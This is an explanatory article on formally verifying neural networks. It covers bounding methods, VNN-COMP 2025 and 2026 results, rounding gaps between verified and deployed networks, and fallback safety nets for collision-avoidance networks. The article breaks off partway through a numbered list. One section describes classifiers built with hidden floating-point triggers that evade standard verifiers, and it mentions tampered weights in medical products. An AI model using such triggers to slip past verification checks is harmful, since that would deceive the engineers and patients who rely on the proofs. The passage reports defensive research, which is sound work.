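Take a network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between $-1$ and $1$, and two hidden neurons:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2.$$

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that $y$ is at most 3, or better, at most 2.5.

The crudest method is interval arithmetic, which tracks the lowest and highest value of each quantity separately. Both $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ lie between $-2$ and $2$, so each neuron's output lies between 0 and 2, and $y$ is at most 4. This bound is correct but proves neither claim. For $y$ to reach 4, both expressions would have to equal 2, which would require $x_1 = 2$, a value outside its range. Interval arithmetic does not rule this out because it ignores that the two neurons share their inputs.

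A linear bound keeps that connection. Between $z = -2$ and $z = 2$, the graph of ReLU never rises above the straight line joining its two end points, so

$$\text{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{z}{2} + 1.$$

Applying this to both neurons and adding gives

$$y \le \frac{x_1 + x_2}{2} + 1 + \frac{x_1 - x_2}{2} + 1 = x_1 + 2 \le 3.$$

The $x_2$ terms cancel. The method proves that $y$ is at most 3, but can't prove the claim about 2.5.

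The gap closes if the verifier splits the problem according to the sign of each neuron's input. In each case the network is linear:

- If both sums are positive or zero, $y = 2x_1$, which is at most 2.
- If only $x_1 + x_2$ is positive, $y = x_1 + x_2$, which is at most 2.
- If only $x_1 - x_2$ is positive, $y = x_1 - x_2$, which is at most 2.
- If neither is positive, $y = 0$.

The maximum is therefore exactly 2, and the network reaches it at $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$.

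| Method | Upper limit on $y$ | "$y$ is at most 3" | "$y$ is at most 2.5" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 4 | Not proved | Not proved |
| Linear bound | 3 | Proved | Not proved |
| Splitting on each sign | 2 | Proved | Proved |

All three methods are sound, but only splitting is complete.

Modern verifiers combine the last two methods in a procedure called branch and bound, which splits only where the linear bound is too loose. To prove the 2.5 claim, the verifier first splits on the sign of $x_1 + x_2$. Where that sum is negative, $h_1$ is zero and the linear bound on $h_2$ gives $y \le 2$, which settles this branch. Where the sum is positive, the bound is still 3, so the verifier splits again on the sign of $x_1 - x_2$, for a total of three cases instead of four.

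### Why exact verification is NP-complete

Each unstable neuron can double the number of cases, so ten can give 1,024. If all 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network were unstable, there would be about $2 \times 10^{90}$ cases. In practice, many neurons are stable over a small $D$, many combinations of signs can't occur together, and good bounds let a verifier settle large groups of cases at once. But no known method avoids exponential growth on every network, because the problem is NP-complete.

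Finding a counterexample is in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Once the sign of every neuron's input is fixed, the network becomes linear, and a standard algorithm can quickly determine whether some input in $D$ fits those signs and breaks the property. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be translated into it. The *Reluplex* paper proved that finding a counterexample for a ReLU network is NP-complete by translating 3-SAT into it. 3-SAT is the problem of assigning true or false to variables so that every clause in a list (such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$") is true.

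Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe test problems that use such a translation. Its main steps fit in a few lines. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The neuron

$$\text{ReLU}(c - a - b)$$

outputs 1 when the example clause is false and 0 when it is true, so the sum of one such neuron per clause is zero only if every clause holds. The inputs may also take values between 0 and 1, which mean nothing in logic. For each variable $x$, the expression

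$$\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(2x - 1)$$

is zero at 0 and at 1 and positive in between, so it exposes such values. A formula with $v$ variables and $c$ clauses becomes a network with one hidden layer of $c + 2v$ neurons. The property "no input makes both totals zero" is true exactly when the formula has no solution. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore be fast on 3-SAT, and so on every problem in NP.

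This concerns the worst case. In 2026 four tools solved all 100 of these test problems, which had up to 100 variables. Two other tools found all 50 counterexamples but none of the 50 proofs, because a proof has to cover every case, while one lucky guess is enough to find a counterexample.

### How current verifiers work

*Reluplex* (2017) extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear constraints. It first treats each neuron's input and output as separate variables, with only loose constraints between them. For the example network and the claim that $y$ is at most 2.5, it might propose $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$, $h_1 = 2$ and $h_2 = 1$ as a counterexample, since $y$ would then be 3. But $h_1$ should be 1 for those inputs, so the algorithm corrects it, which makes another value wrong, and so on. It splits the problem by a neuron's sign only after repeated corrections to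 that neuron have failed. NeuralSAT, a current tool from George Mason University, keeps the solver framework but also computes bounds. When a combination of signs cannot produce a counterexample, it records the reason and skips other combinations that would fail for the same reason.

The strongest current tool, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. For the lower bound on each ReLU, it can use any line $\alpha z$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, since all such lines lie on or below ReLU. In the example network, $\alpha = 1$ for both neurons gives $y \ge 2x_1$, which only guarantees $y \ge -2$, whereas $\alpha = 0$ gives $y \ge 0$, the true minimum. The tool automatically adjusts the slope for every neuron to tighten the final bound. Each split also restricts the inputs, for instance to those where $x_1 + x_2$ is positive, and the tool adds this restriction to the bound with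 an adjustable weight, β. These calculations are simple arithmetic on large arrays, so a graphics processor can bound many branches at once.

A verifier can split the inputs instead of the neurons. Cutting the range of $x_1$ at 0 and 0.5 gives three pieces, on which the linear method bounds $y$ by 1.33, 1.8 and 2.4. This proves that $y$ is at most 2.5. Splitting the inputs works well for an ACAS Xu network, which has five, but not for an image network with thousands. It is also incomplete. However finely the verifier cuts the inputs, its bound near the corner $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ stays slightly above 2, so it cannot prove the true claim that $y$ is at most 2.

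Set-based tools push a whole shape through the network, layer by layer, and check that the final shape lies inside $P$. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, and PyRAT, from the French research agency CEA, mainly use zonotopes, which are shapes defined by a centre point and a list of directions. In the example, the possible pairs of sums form a diamond with corners at $(2, 0)$, $(0, 2)$, $(-2, 0)$ and $(0, -2)$. A zonotope represents this diamond exactly, whereas interval arithmetic would replace it with a square. But a zonotope can't represent the bend that an unstable ReLU creates, so the tool has to enlarge the zonotope at each one. The final range for $y$ is $-1$ to 3, which has the same upper limit as the linear bound. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, and nnenum, from Stony Brook University, use star sets, which can represent each linear piece exactly but result in many pieces.

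Most tools search for a counterexample before they try to prove a property. A common method starts from a random input and repeatedly moves it in the direction that brings the output closest to a violation. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry in the 2026 competition, does this, then tries linear bounds, and stops if those fail. Splitting, which SuperSimple omits, helps mainly with proofs. Ladner and colleagues report that SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs, while the winner found 1,182 counterexamples and 1,982 proofs.

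### Training a network that is easier to prove things about

The same function can be easy or hard to verify depending on how the network computes it. Suppose $z$ is always positive over $D$, so that its neuron is stable. For any constant $k$,

$$z = \text{ReLU}(z - k) - \text{ReLU}(k - z) + k,$$

and if $k$ lies within the range of $z$, one stable neuron has become two unstable ones without any change in the output. A tool called ReluSplitter rewrites networks to destabilise neurons in this general way, as a source of harder test problems. Developers can also work in the opposite direction, by training the network so that its bounds come out tight.

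Ordinary training lowers the error on the training examples. Certified training also bounds the network's outputs for all inputs near each example, and adjusts the weights to lower the worst error those bounds allow. The bounds have to be computed millions of times, so the method usually uses interval arithmetic, which is fast. Current versions combine this worst-case error with the error on the most damaging nearby inputs that a quick search can find.

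The drawback is lower accuracy. Ladner and colleagues give results for image classifiers that Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained with recent methods. CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes. The second column gives the largest change allowed to each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Images | Allowed change | Correct | Correct and proved robust |
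|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 steps | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 steps | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 step | 41.2% | 27.8% |

Good classifiers trained without this constraint get more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images right. Even the mildest setting therefore more than triples the error rate on ordinary photographs, in exchange for protection against changes that a person would hardly see. That would be a bad trade-off for a system that reads medical scans, because missing cancers on ordinary scans is a greater danger than such changes.

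Some of the shortfall in the last column comes from the verifier's time limit. A wider CIFAR-10 network, trained for changes of two steps, was correct on 85.4% of images, but α,β-CROWN proved it robust on only 60.3%. The verifier reached its limit of 1,000 seconds per image on another 14.3%, compared with 6.6% for the narrower network. The wider network may be the more robust of the two, but that will remain unknown until a faster verifier settles the remaining cases.

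### Guarantees with a probability attached

Two statistical methods work on networks of any size because they only require running the network, but both give a weaker guarantee than a proof.

Randomised smoothing certifies a modified classifier. It makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every input value, and the most common answer has a probability of at least $p$, where $p$ is above one half. Then no change to the input with a Euclidean length below

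$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a share $p$ of a normal distribution lies.

The formula is exact, but $p$ has to be estimated by sampling. If 10,000 noisy copies all give the same answer, the rule of three gives a lower bound of 0.9997 for $p$ with 95% confidence. With $\sigma = 0.25$, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1, $R$ is about 0.86. This limits the Euclidean length of the change to the whole image, so a change spread evenly over 150,528 input values can alter each by only slightly more than half a step on the 0 to 255 scale. The certificate has a 5% chance of being wrong, each answer takes 10,000 runs of the network, and the noise makes some images harder to classify.

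Conformal prediction starts with a random sample of inputs from $D$ and the network's outputs for them. In its simplest form, if $m$ is the largest of 999 sampled outputs, the chance that the output for the next random input exceeds $m$ is at most one in 1,000, averaged over possible samples. This bound requires no assumption about the network, but it assumes that the next input comes from the same distribution as the sample.

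The hand-worked network shows how much weaker this is. The claim that $y$ is at most 1.999 is false, but only about one random input in 4,000 violates it, so a sample of 999 inputs has a 78% chance of containing no violation. That violation rate may not matter to an engineer concerned with average performance, but one who needs a rate of one in a billion would need about a billion samples, as with ordinary testing.

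NNV uses conformal prediction, a sampling method, for some larger networks. In 2025 it reported that 190 of 200 robustness properties held for a pair of image classifiers, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29 of the 200. At least 19 of NNV's positive results therefore conflicted with a counterexample. The sampling method is the likely source of these conflicts, since α,β-CROWN could prove only 100 of the properties.

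### The verification competition

Researchers have compared verifiers every year since 2020 in VNN-COMP, the competition that supplied many of the problems in the previous section. An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances whose time limits add up to no more than six hours, although the 2026 organisers let two benchmarks exceed that limit. Entrants tune their tools in advance, and the organisers then run every tool on rented cloud machines of equal cost. In 2025 a team could choose a machine with 64 processor cores and no graphics processor, or one of two machines with fewer cores and a graphics processor.

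A correct proof or counterexample scores 10 points, no answer scores zero, and a wrong verdict loses 150. One error cancels 15 correct answers, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if the guess has more than a 93.75% chance of being right. Nobody knows the right answer to most instances in advance, so when two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce an input that breaks the property. The organisers scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, and add up each tool's scaled scores across the benchmarks.

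The 2025 competition had 25 benchmarks. The 16 that received votes from at least half of the participants formed the regular track, and the other nine formed an extended track. Eight teams entered and one withdrew. α,β-CROWN won with 1,566.9 out of a possible 1,600 points and solved 2,575 regular-track instances. Of the 33.1 points it lost, 32.1 were on the benchmark where NNV reported 190 proofs, because the organisers' strictest scoring rule accepted those reports. When the organisers allowed a small tolerance for rounding, α,β-CROWN scored the full 1,600.

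The next competition, in July 2026, had 24 regular benchmarks, six extended ones and 13 tools. The table gives regular-track results for the seven tools that competed in both years and for the leading new entry.

| Tool | Main method | 2025 score (of 1,600) | Solved | 2026 score (of 2,400) | Solved (of 3,373) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds, branch and bound | 1,566.9 | 2,575 | 2,344.0 | 3,164 |
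| Vibecheck | Mixed | – | – | 2,278.6 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes | 1,228.4 | 2,092 | 1,813.6 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | Solver with bounds | 1,430.2 | 2,437 | 1,725.5 | 2,637 |
| NNV | Star sets | 796.4 | 1,101 | 1,149.5 | 1,991 |
| CORA | Zonotopes | 987.2 | 1,872 | 1,055.5 | 1,776 |
| nnenum | Star sets | 740.3 | 1,596 | 489.3 | 1,378 |
| SobolBox | Sampling | 593.3 | 1,439 | 450.8 | 559 |

The winner solved 94% of the 2026 instances. Benchmark designers raise this figure by choosing problems that somebody has a chance of solving within minutes, but several also lower it by removing any problem that a simple method can already settle.

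Vibecheck's second place is the most surprising result. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built the tool in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming agent. It combines techniques from most of the other tools and finished ahead of verifiers that other teams had been refining for years.

### ACAS Xu, from days to seconds

The collision avoidance networks have been a test since *Reluplex*, so they give the longest record of progress. Kaulen and colleagues note that in 2017 individual proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The competition now checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six properties on one network each. This makes 186 instances, each with a limit of 116 seconds. In 2026 three tools solved all 186. Vibecheck took under six seconds on nearly every one, and its slowest listed time was 18 seconds.

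Part of the gain comes from faster hardware and years of tuning on the same famous problems. But nnenum also solved all 186 in 2025 on a machine without a graphics processor, so much of the gain must come from better algorithms.

In the complete results, 139 instances are true and 47 are false. Six of the 47 are properties 3 and 4 on the three networks that *Reluplex* left out, for which "clear of conflict" can be the right advice. Property 7, which forbids a strong turn when the vertical separation is large, is also false for its network, and three tools found a counterexample in under two seconds. An engineer can now test a draft property, look at the counterexample and correct either the property or the network several times in an afternoon.

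### Networks inside a control loop

Proofs about a closed loop are harder because each step's error feeds the next. Consider a controller that is meant to bring a quantity $s$ to zero. The network computes

$$u = \tfrac{1}{2}\text{ReLU}(s) - \tfrac{1}{2}\text{ReLU}(-s),$$

which equals $s/2$, and the next state is $s - u$. If $s$ starts between $-1$ and 1, its true range halves at every step, and after ten steps it is within 0.001 of zero.

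Interval arithmetic finds that $u$ lies between $-0.5$ and $0.5$, and therefore that $s - u$ lies between $-1.5$ and $1.5$, because it allows $s = 1$ to occur together with $u = -0.5$. The computed range grows by half at each step and reaches $\pm 58$ after ten, so the method can't prove that this stable system is safe. Linear bounds on $u$ in terms of $s$ give a range of $\pm 0.75$ after one step and about $\pm 0.06$ after ten, which is much wider than the true range but narrow enough for a proof.

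A vehicle adds its own equations of motion, which a tool must also enclose between one decision and the next. The tools for such systems have a separate annual competition, and the *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026) presents its results for neural network controllers. The networks steer systems whose state $x$ changes continuously according to

$$\dot{x}(t) = f(x(t), u(x, t)),$$

where $u$ is the network's output. The organisers call it a friendly competition and concede that their choice of problems may suit some tools better than others, so it serves better as a survey of what is possible than as a ranking. The *ARCH-COMP26 Repeatability Evaluation Report* (2026) explains that participants submitted each tool packaged with everything it needs to run, and that all the tools then ran on the same hardware. Other researchers can therefore repeat the results, which matters for evidence that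 might one day support an aircraft's approval.

### The largest networks

The largest network in the 2026 competition was again VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the weights and other numbers set by training). α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the network's properties, with an average time limit of 20 minutes per property. ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 parameters, so in one sense verifiers now handle networks ten thousand times larger.

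However, the number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Another benchmark uses two vision transformers, image classifiers built on the same design as language models, with only about 70,000 parameters each. The benchmark's designers had cut them to two or three layers to make verification feasible. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties within 100 seconds each. Another tool, ACT, reported that all 200 hold, but no other tool could confirm this result. Transformers multiply quantities that both depend on the input, and straight lines bound such products less tightly than they bound a ReLU. For three traffic-sign classifiers whose neurons output only $+1$ or $-1$, no tool proved any property, though α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples among 45 instances.

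The number of cases also depends on the size of $D$. Some of the VGG16 properties let only one pixel change, which leaves most neurons stable. Larger changes make more neurons unstable and so increase the number of cases.

Verification tools can now readily handle networks that give collision avoidance advice. Networks that read medical images often have tens of millions of parameters, which is not too many in itself, but their large inputs make them harder to verify. A digital mammogram has around ten million pixels, some 70 times the number of input values that VGG16 takes. Large language models are much harder still. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG16, and its transformer architecture adds to the difficulty. A hospital that wanted to use such a model to advise clinicians could test it and sample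 its behaviour, but could not expect any of these tools to prove a property of the whole model.

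## Checking that the proof covers the deployed system

A verifier's proof usually concerns an idealised network that computes with exact numbers. The network in an aircraft or a hospital runs on a processor that rounds almost every result. Engineers may also have converted its weights to a shorter number format, and other software prepares its inputs. These differences between the network that the verifier checked and the one that runs are called the implementation gap. They mean that a property can hold for the idealised network and fail in the product.

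### Why the order of addition matters

Computers usually store fractions and very large numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and a separate exponent. The double-precision format keeps 53 binary digits. Just above $2^{53}$ it can represent only even numbers, so the processor has to round $2^{53}+1$. If it rounds down, then

$$(2^{53} + 1) - 2^{53} = 0, \qquad (2^{53} - 2^{53}) + 1 = 1.$$

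The number format can also change the result. With the usual rounding, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$, evaluated from left to right, is 1 in exact arithmetic and in double precision, but 0 in single precision, the 32-bit format that the main machine-learning libraries use by default.

A neuron may add up thousands of products. A graphics processor splits this work among many parallel units, and the order of addition can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs in a batch. Two machines that load the same network file can therefore give slightly different outputs.

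Rounding can also break a property that is true in exact arithmetic. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of softsign, a function that some networks use in place of ReLU:

$$\text{softsign}(x) = \frac{x}{1 + |x|}.$$

In exact arithmetic, this function never decreases as $x$ grows, but in single precision, raising $x$ from 15 to 15.000003 lowers the output from 0.9375 to 0.93749994.

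### Networks built to deceive verifiers

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish two meanings of "sound". A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the output that exact arithmetic would give, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed network could produce. The team proved that theoretical soundness does not guarantee practical soundness for interval arithmetic or for the more advanced bounding methods that current verifiers use.

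They then built networks to exploit the difference, each with a neuron whose output depends on how the machine does its arithmetic. The hardest version for a verifier adds 512 ones, then adds $2^{53}$, then subtracts $2^{53}$. In that order, no rounding occurs and the answer is 512. If the machine starts with $2^{53}$ instead, each 1 is lost to rounding when it is added, and the answer is 0. A verifier that follows the written order computes a range from 512 to 512, which excludes 0.

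The team added such neurons to a handwritten-digit classifier so that the unexpected value changed its answers. The classifier was right on 98.11% of test images in some environments and 0.11% in others. For one network on a graphics processor, switching from batches of ten images to single images alone caused this drop.

Szász and colleagues tested ten configurations of eight verifiers, including β-CROWN, a method used in the tool that won the 2025 and 2026 competitions. A configuration passed if it detected the hidden behaviour on all of the first 100 test images.

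| What triggers the hidden behaviour | Configurations that detected it |
|---|---|
| A different number format | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easy version | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder version | 4 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest version | 0 of 10 |

The team attributes the four passes on the harder version to luck, since those methods don't guarantee them. The verifiers failed on the hardest version, which involves an order of addition that is possible but did not occur in any of the eight environments the team tried.

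### What this implies when there is no attacker

Training would not normally produce a weight of $2^{53}$ and another that exactly cancels it. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) examined how much rounding matters for ordinary networks, using three image classifiers and a program that certifies local robustness. The program computes with exact fractions, and its developers had formally verified it, but their proof assumed that the network's arithmetic was also exact.

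Murray searched around every certified test image, at the distances normally used for these classifiers, and found no image that the single-precision network would classify differently. A search over both starting points and distances did find false certificates, but only at distances below about two millionths. A single-step change in one pixel's brightness is about 2,000 times larger.

Murray then altered the digit classifier by adding one million to the output of every neuron in its last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the next layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, and accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but the rounding errors grew about a millionfold. The program still certified 9,549 images, and the search found counterexamples for 24 of them. For a similarly altered classifier of colour photographs, the search found counterexamples to 7.9% of the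 certificates.

Rounding is therefore a minor risk for a network that a manufacturer has trained itself, as long as the property holds with some margin. It matters more when the margin is small. Manino and colleagues translated 208 false properties from the verification competition into C code, and for two of them none of the known counterexamples still worked. Rounding could just as easily make a true property false. Engineers can allow for this by proving a slightly stronger property than they need. If they need $y$ to be at most 2.5, they can prove that it is at most 2.4 in exact arithmetic and show separately that rounding adds less than 0.1.

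A hospital that buys a scan reader is in a weaker position because it did not produce the weights. A dishonest supplier, or someone who tampered with the supplier's files, could hide a trigger that a standard verifier would miss.

### Wrong verdicts in the competition

The problem arose without any attacker at the 2025 verification competition. Kaulen and colleagues report that some counterexamples broke a property on one machine but not on another. The organisers therefore published two sets of scores. One counted a counterexample only if it broke the property exactly on the evaluation machine, and the other allowed an error of one millionth. Under the looser rule, NeuralSAT lost 70 points and NNV lost 99. Wu (2025), in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, told the participants that the only change in ranking was between fifth and sixth place.

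The number of incorrect results changed much more. The table gives the regular-track counts for tools with at least one.

| Tool | 2025, exact rule | 2025, with tolerance | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Agate | – | – | 955 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 14 |
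| ACT | – | – | 10 |

The tolerance raised the counts because it made more counterexamples valid, and each of these contradicted any tool that had reported a proof. But a property can be true as written and false once the limits are relaxed, so a proof and a counterexample can both be right. Ladner and colleagues describe the compromise adopted in 2026. The organisers ran every counterexample in one fixed software environment. An input that came within 0.0001 of breaking the property earned full points but did not count against other tools. They acknowledge that the verdict on the closest cases still depends on numerical details.

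These counts combine two kinds of mistake. A tool may report a proof of a false property, which is dangerous, or report a violation without a valid counterexample, which mainly wastes an engineer's time. Agate, an unfinished tool, had no counterexample accepted in 2026, so most of its 955 errors are probably of the second kind. NeuralSAT's 94 errors were 3.4% of its definite verdicts, while the winner made one error in 3,165. The organisers detected no errors from Vibecheck, the tool two researchers wrote with an AI agent.

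### Test problems with known answers

If every tool wrongly reports a proof of the same property, nobody notices. Some benchmarks address this by using properties that the designer already knows to be true or false.

The α,β-CROWN team designed SoundnessBench so that every property in it is false, so a tool that reports a proof very likely has a bug. The team hid the counterexamples where standard search methods have trouble finding them. The networks that encode 3-SAT formulas can also reveal such bugs, because their designer knows which formulas have a solution.

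Manino and colleagues built 912 such problems for tools that verify C programs. An earlier version of their benchmark exposed an incorrectly implemented proof technique in ESBMC, a tool that some of them help to develop. The error had gone unnoticed through two annual releases. After ESBMC's developers corrected it, the tool's wrong verdicts on the current benchmark fell from 295 to zero.

A verifier's good record on known problems is only test evidence. If it correctly rejects all 50 false properties in a test, the rule of three implies, at 95% confidence, that it could still accept up to 6% of such properties. This bound applies only to problems like those in the test.

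### Closing the rounding gap

Fixed-point arithmetic keeps the order of addition from affecting the result. Suppose every input and weight is a whole multiple of 1/256. Each product is then an exact multiple of 1/65,536, and the processor can add the products as whole numbers, which gives the same total in any order. It rounds only once per neuron, by at most 1/512, when it converts the total back to a multiple of 1/256. Szász and colleagues mention this approach as a route to practically sound verification. The engineer has to rule out totals too large for the hardware, and the coarser weights may make the network less accurate. Converting the weights also changes the network, so the proof has to use the converted weights.

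An engineer who keeps floating-point arithmetic can instead fix the order in which the machine adds numbers. Szász and colleagues show that interval bounds are practically sound if the machine always follows that order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding. This is more realistic for a simple flight computer than for a graphics processor that schedules its work differently from run to run.

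Another option is to verify the program that runs, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues gave eight software verifiers 15 minutes of processor time on each of 912 problems. On average, the tools answered 11% correctly and 3% incorrectly. CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371, but also gave 121 wrong ones. ESBMC solved 162 problems and gave no wrong answers. The tools solved an average of 42% of the problems about single layers. Of the 296 problems about small control networks, CBMC solved 80 and the other seven tools solved none. Those networks have at most 512 neurons, so the 300-neuron collision avoidance networks are near the limit of this method.

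Murray's own solution adds an allowance for rounding to a fast robustness check. Let $m$ be the margin between the network's highest score and the next highest, and let $L$ be a limit on how much the margin can change per unit of distance between inputs. In exact arithmetic, the answer is the same everywhere within distance $\varepsilon$ if $m > L\varepsilon$. Murray requires

$$m > L\varepsilon + E,$$

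where $E$ is an upper limit on the total effect of rounding on the margins, for the given input and for every other input within that distance. With $m = 2$, $L = 6$ and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the ordinary check passes by 0.2. The new one passes if $E$ is 0.05 and fails if it is 0.5.

| Images | Certified, exact arithmetic | Certified, allowing for rounding | With measured errors |
|---|---|---|---|
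| Handwritten digits | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Clothing | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

For the last column, Murray also ran each network in double precision and used the results to tighten $E$. The check takes milliseconds per image, and it rejected every certificate that the earlier searches had refuted.

The method certifies nothing in half precision, a 16-bit format. The bound on the rounding error in a sum, relative to the total size of its terms, is roughly the number of terms times the error of one operation. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, and one half-precision operation can be off by one part in 2,048, so the bound is 1.5 times the total size of the terms, which is too large to be useful. The method is also limited to robustness around given inputs in networks with a simple layered structure.

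### Checking the verifier

Ordinary bugs in a verifier can lead to false proofs, just as rounding can. One remedy is for the verifier to output a proof that a separate program can check. For the small network in the previous section, the proof that $y$ is at most 2.5 has three cases, and a verifier could list each case with the inequality that settles it. The checker would confirm that the cases cover every input and redo the arithmetic in exact fractions, so it would reject a false proof caused by a mistake in the verifier's search. The checker doesn't have to search for anything itself, so it can be short enough for people to inspect or prove correct.

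Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition. Such proofs can be large, because a verifier that split a problem into a million cases would have to record all of them. Even a checked proof applies only to the idealised network, unless its inequalities allow for rounding.

Developers can instead prove the verifier itself correct, but Murray's counterexamples show that this can also leave a gap. The program that issued the false certificates met its specification, which assumed exact arithmetic in the network. Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has checked the theory behind Murray's replacement, but the certifier that produced the results is a separate Python program of about 2,000 lines that has not been proved correct. Murray tested it against the older verified program and found that the parts they share gave identical results.

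Similar gaps have caused failures outside machine learning. A formally verified cryptographic library gave wrong outputs because of a bug in the layer that handles processor-specific instructions, according to Symbolic Software (2026), a critic of the library's developer. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026), who makes verified libraries, recommends stating exactly what the proofs cover, which specification they use and what they assume.

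### Cheaper proofs for the surrounding code

A network is only one part of a product. In a scan reader, ordinary code opens the image file, rescales the pixels, calls the network and displays the score. Engineers could already prove such code correct, but the proofs usually took too much work to be practical. The proof of seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years.

AI has sharply reduced the work of writing proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the Claude model proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). People could not review that much by hand and don't need to. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that a language model's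 mistakes do no harm here, because a small proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

The proofs are about compiled code, the instructions that the processor executes. Such a proof remains valid even if the compiler, which translates source code into instructions, has a bug. Leip (2026) explains this advantage in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, which describes a similar proof about a complete program on x86, the processor family in most servers.

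EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that 239 test programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs apply to inputs under 64 megabytes and to programs running on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system.

Such a proof would show that a damaged image file can't crash the scan reader. With a fuller specification, engineers could also prove that the code converts degrees to radians correctly before it calls a collision avoidance network. Verifiers and proof checkers are ordinary software, so verifying them should also become more practical when proofs take less work to produce. Murray has already used AI models to help develop the Rocq proofs.

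None of this makes the network's answers right, since a scan reader that labelled every mammogram healthy would still exit normally each time. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs take less effort, the main difficulty becomes writing the specification and choosing the model. For a network that looks for tumours, the missing specification is still the obstacle, even if the proof itself is easy.

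### A checklist for the assessor

An assessor should settle six points before relying on a proof about a network, and review them again whenever the manufacturer updates the product.

| Item | What to establish |
|---|---|
| Exact weights | The verifier read the same file that the product loads. Comparing cryptographic hashes, short codes that change if the file does, can confirm this. If engineers converted the weights for the product, the proof must use the converted ones. |
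| Number format | The proof allows for the precision of the weights, the inputs and the running totals, and for how the processor treats extremely small numbers. |
| Hardware | The manufacturer has stated the processor, software libraries and batch size used in service. Repeated runs on the same input give identical outputs, or the proof covers the variation. |
| Input preprocessing | The property uses the same units and scaling as the code that feeds the network. An intruder 3 degrees off the nose, for example, should reach the network as 0.052 radians. |
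| Verifier version | The manufacturer has recorded the exact version and settings, and that version gives no false proofs on problems with known answers when run with those settings. |
| Independent check | A proof checker, or a second verifier that shares no code with the first, confirms the result. Engineers have also run borderline inputs on the product's own hardware. |

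## Adding a checked fallback around the network

An engineer who can't prove that a network always gives a safe answer can add a simpler part that limits the effects of the network's mistakes. One option is a safety net, a stored table of correct answers that overrides the network wherever engineers know it is wrong or could not show that it is right. This requires having the correct answers in advance. Another option is run-time assurance, in which a monitor watches the vehicle and switches control to a simple backup when danger is near. The monitor must recognise danger reliably, and the backup must always be able to escape it.

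### Building a safety net

Collision avoidance suits a safety net because a reference table of correct answers already exists, but the table exceeds the memory on board. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), a study from the German Aerospace Center, reports that the raw calculation behind ACAS X fills hundreds of gigabytes. Even after being thinned roughly 180-fold, the table for horizontal advice would need at least four gigabytes to run, while a current flight management computer has 512 megabytes.

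The German team replaced the table with small networks and stored corrections for the networks' errors. The team worked with HorizontalCAS, which advises turns, and VerticalCAS, which advises climbs and descents. Both are simplified, open-source relatives of ACAS X. The steps for HorizontalCAS are as follows.

1. Take the reference table. It covers 32 distances to the intruder, 41 directions and 41 relative headings, or 53,792 grid points, for each of 40 combinations of previous advisory and time to closest approach. That makes about 2.15 million points.
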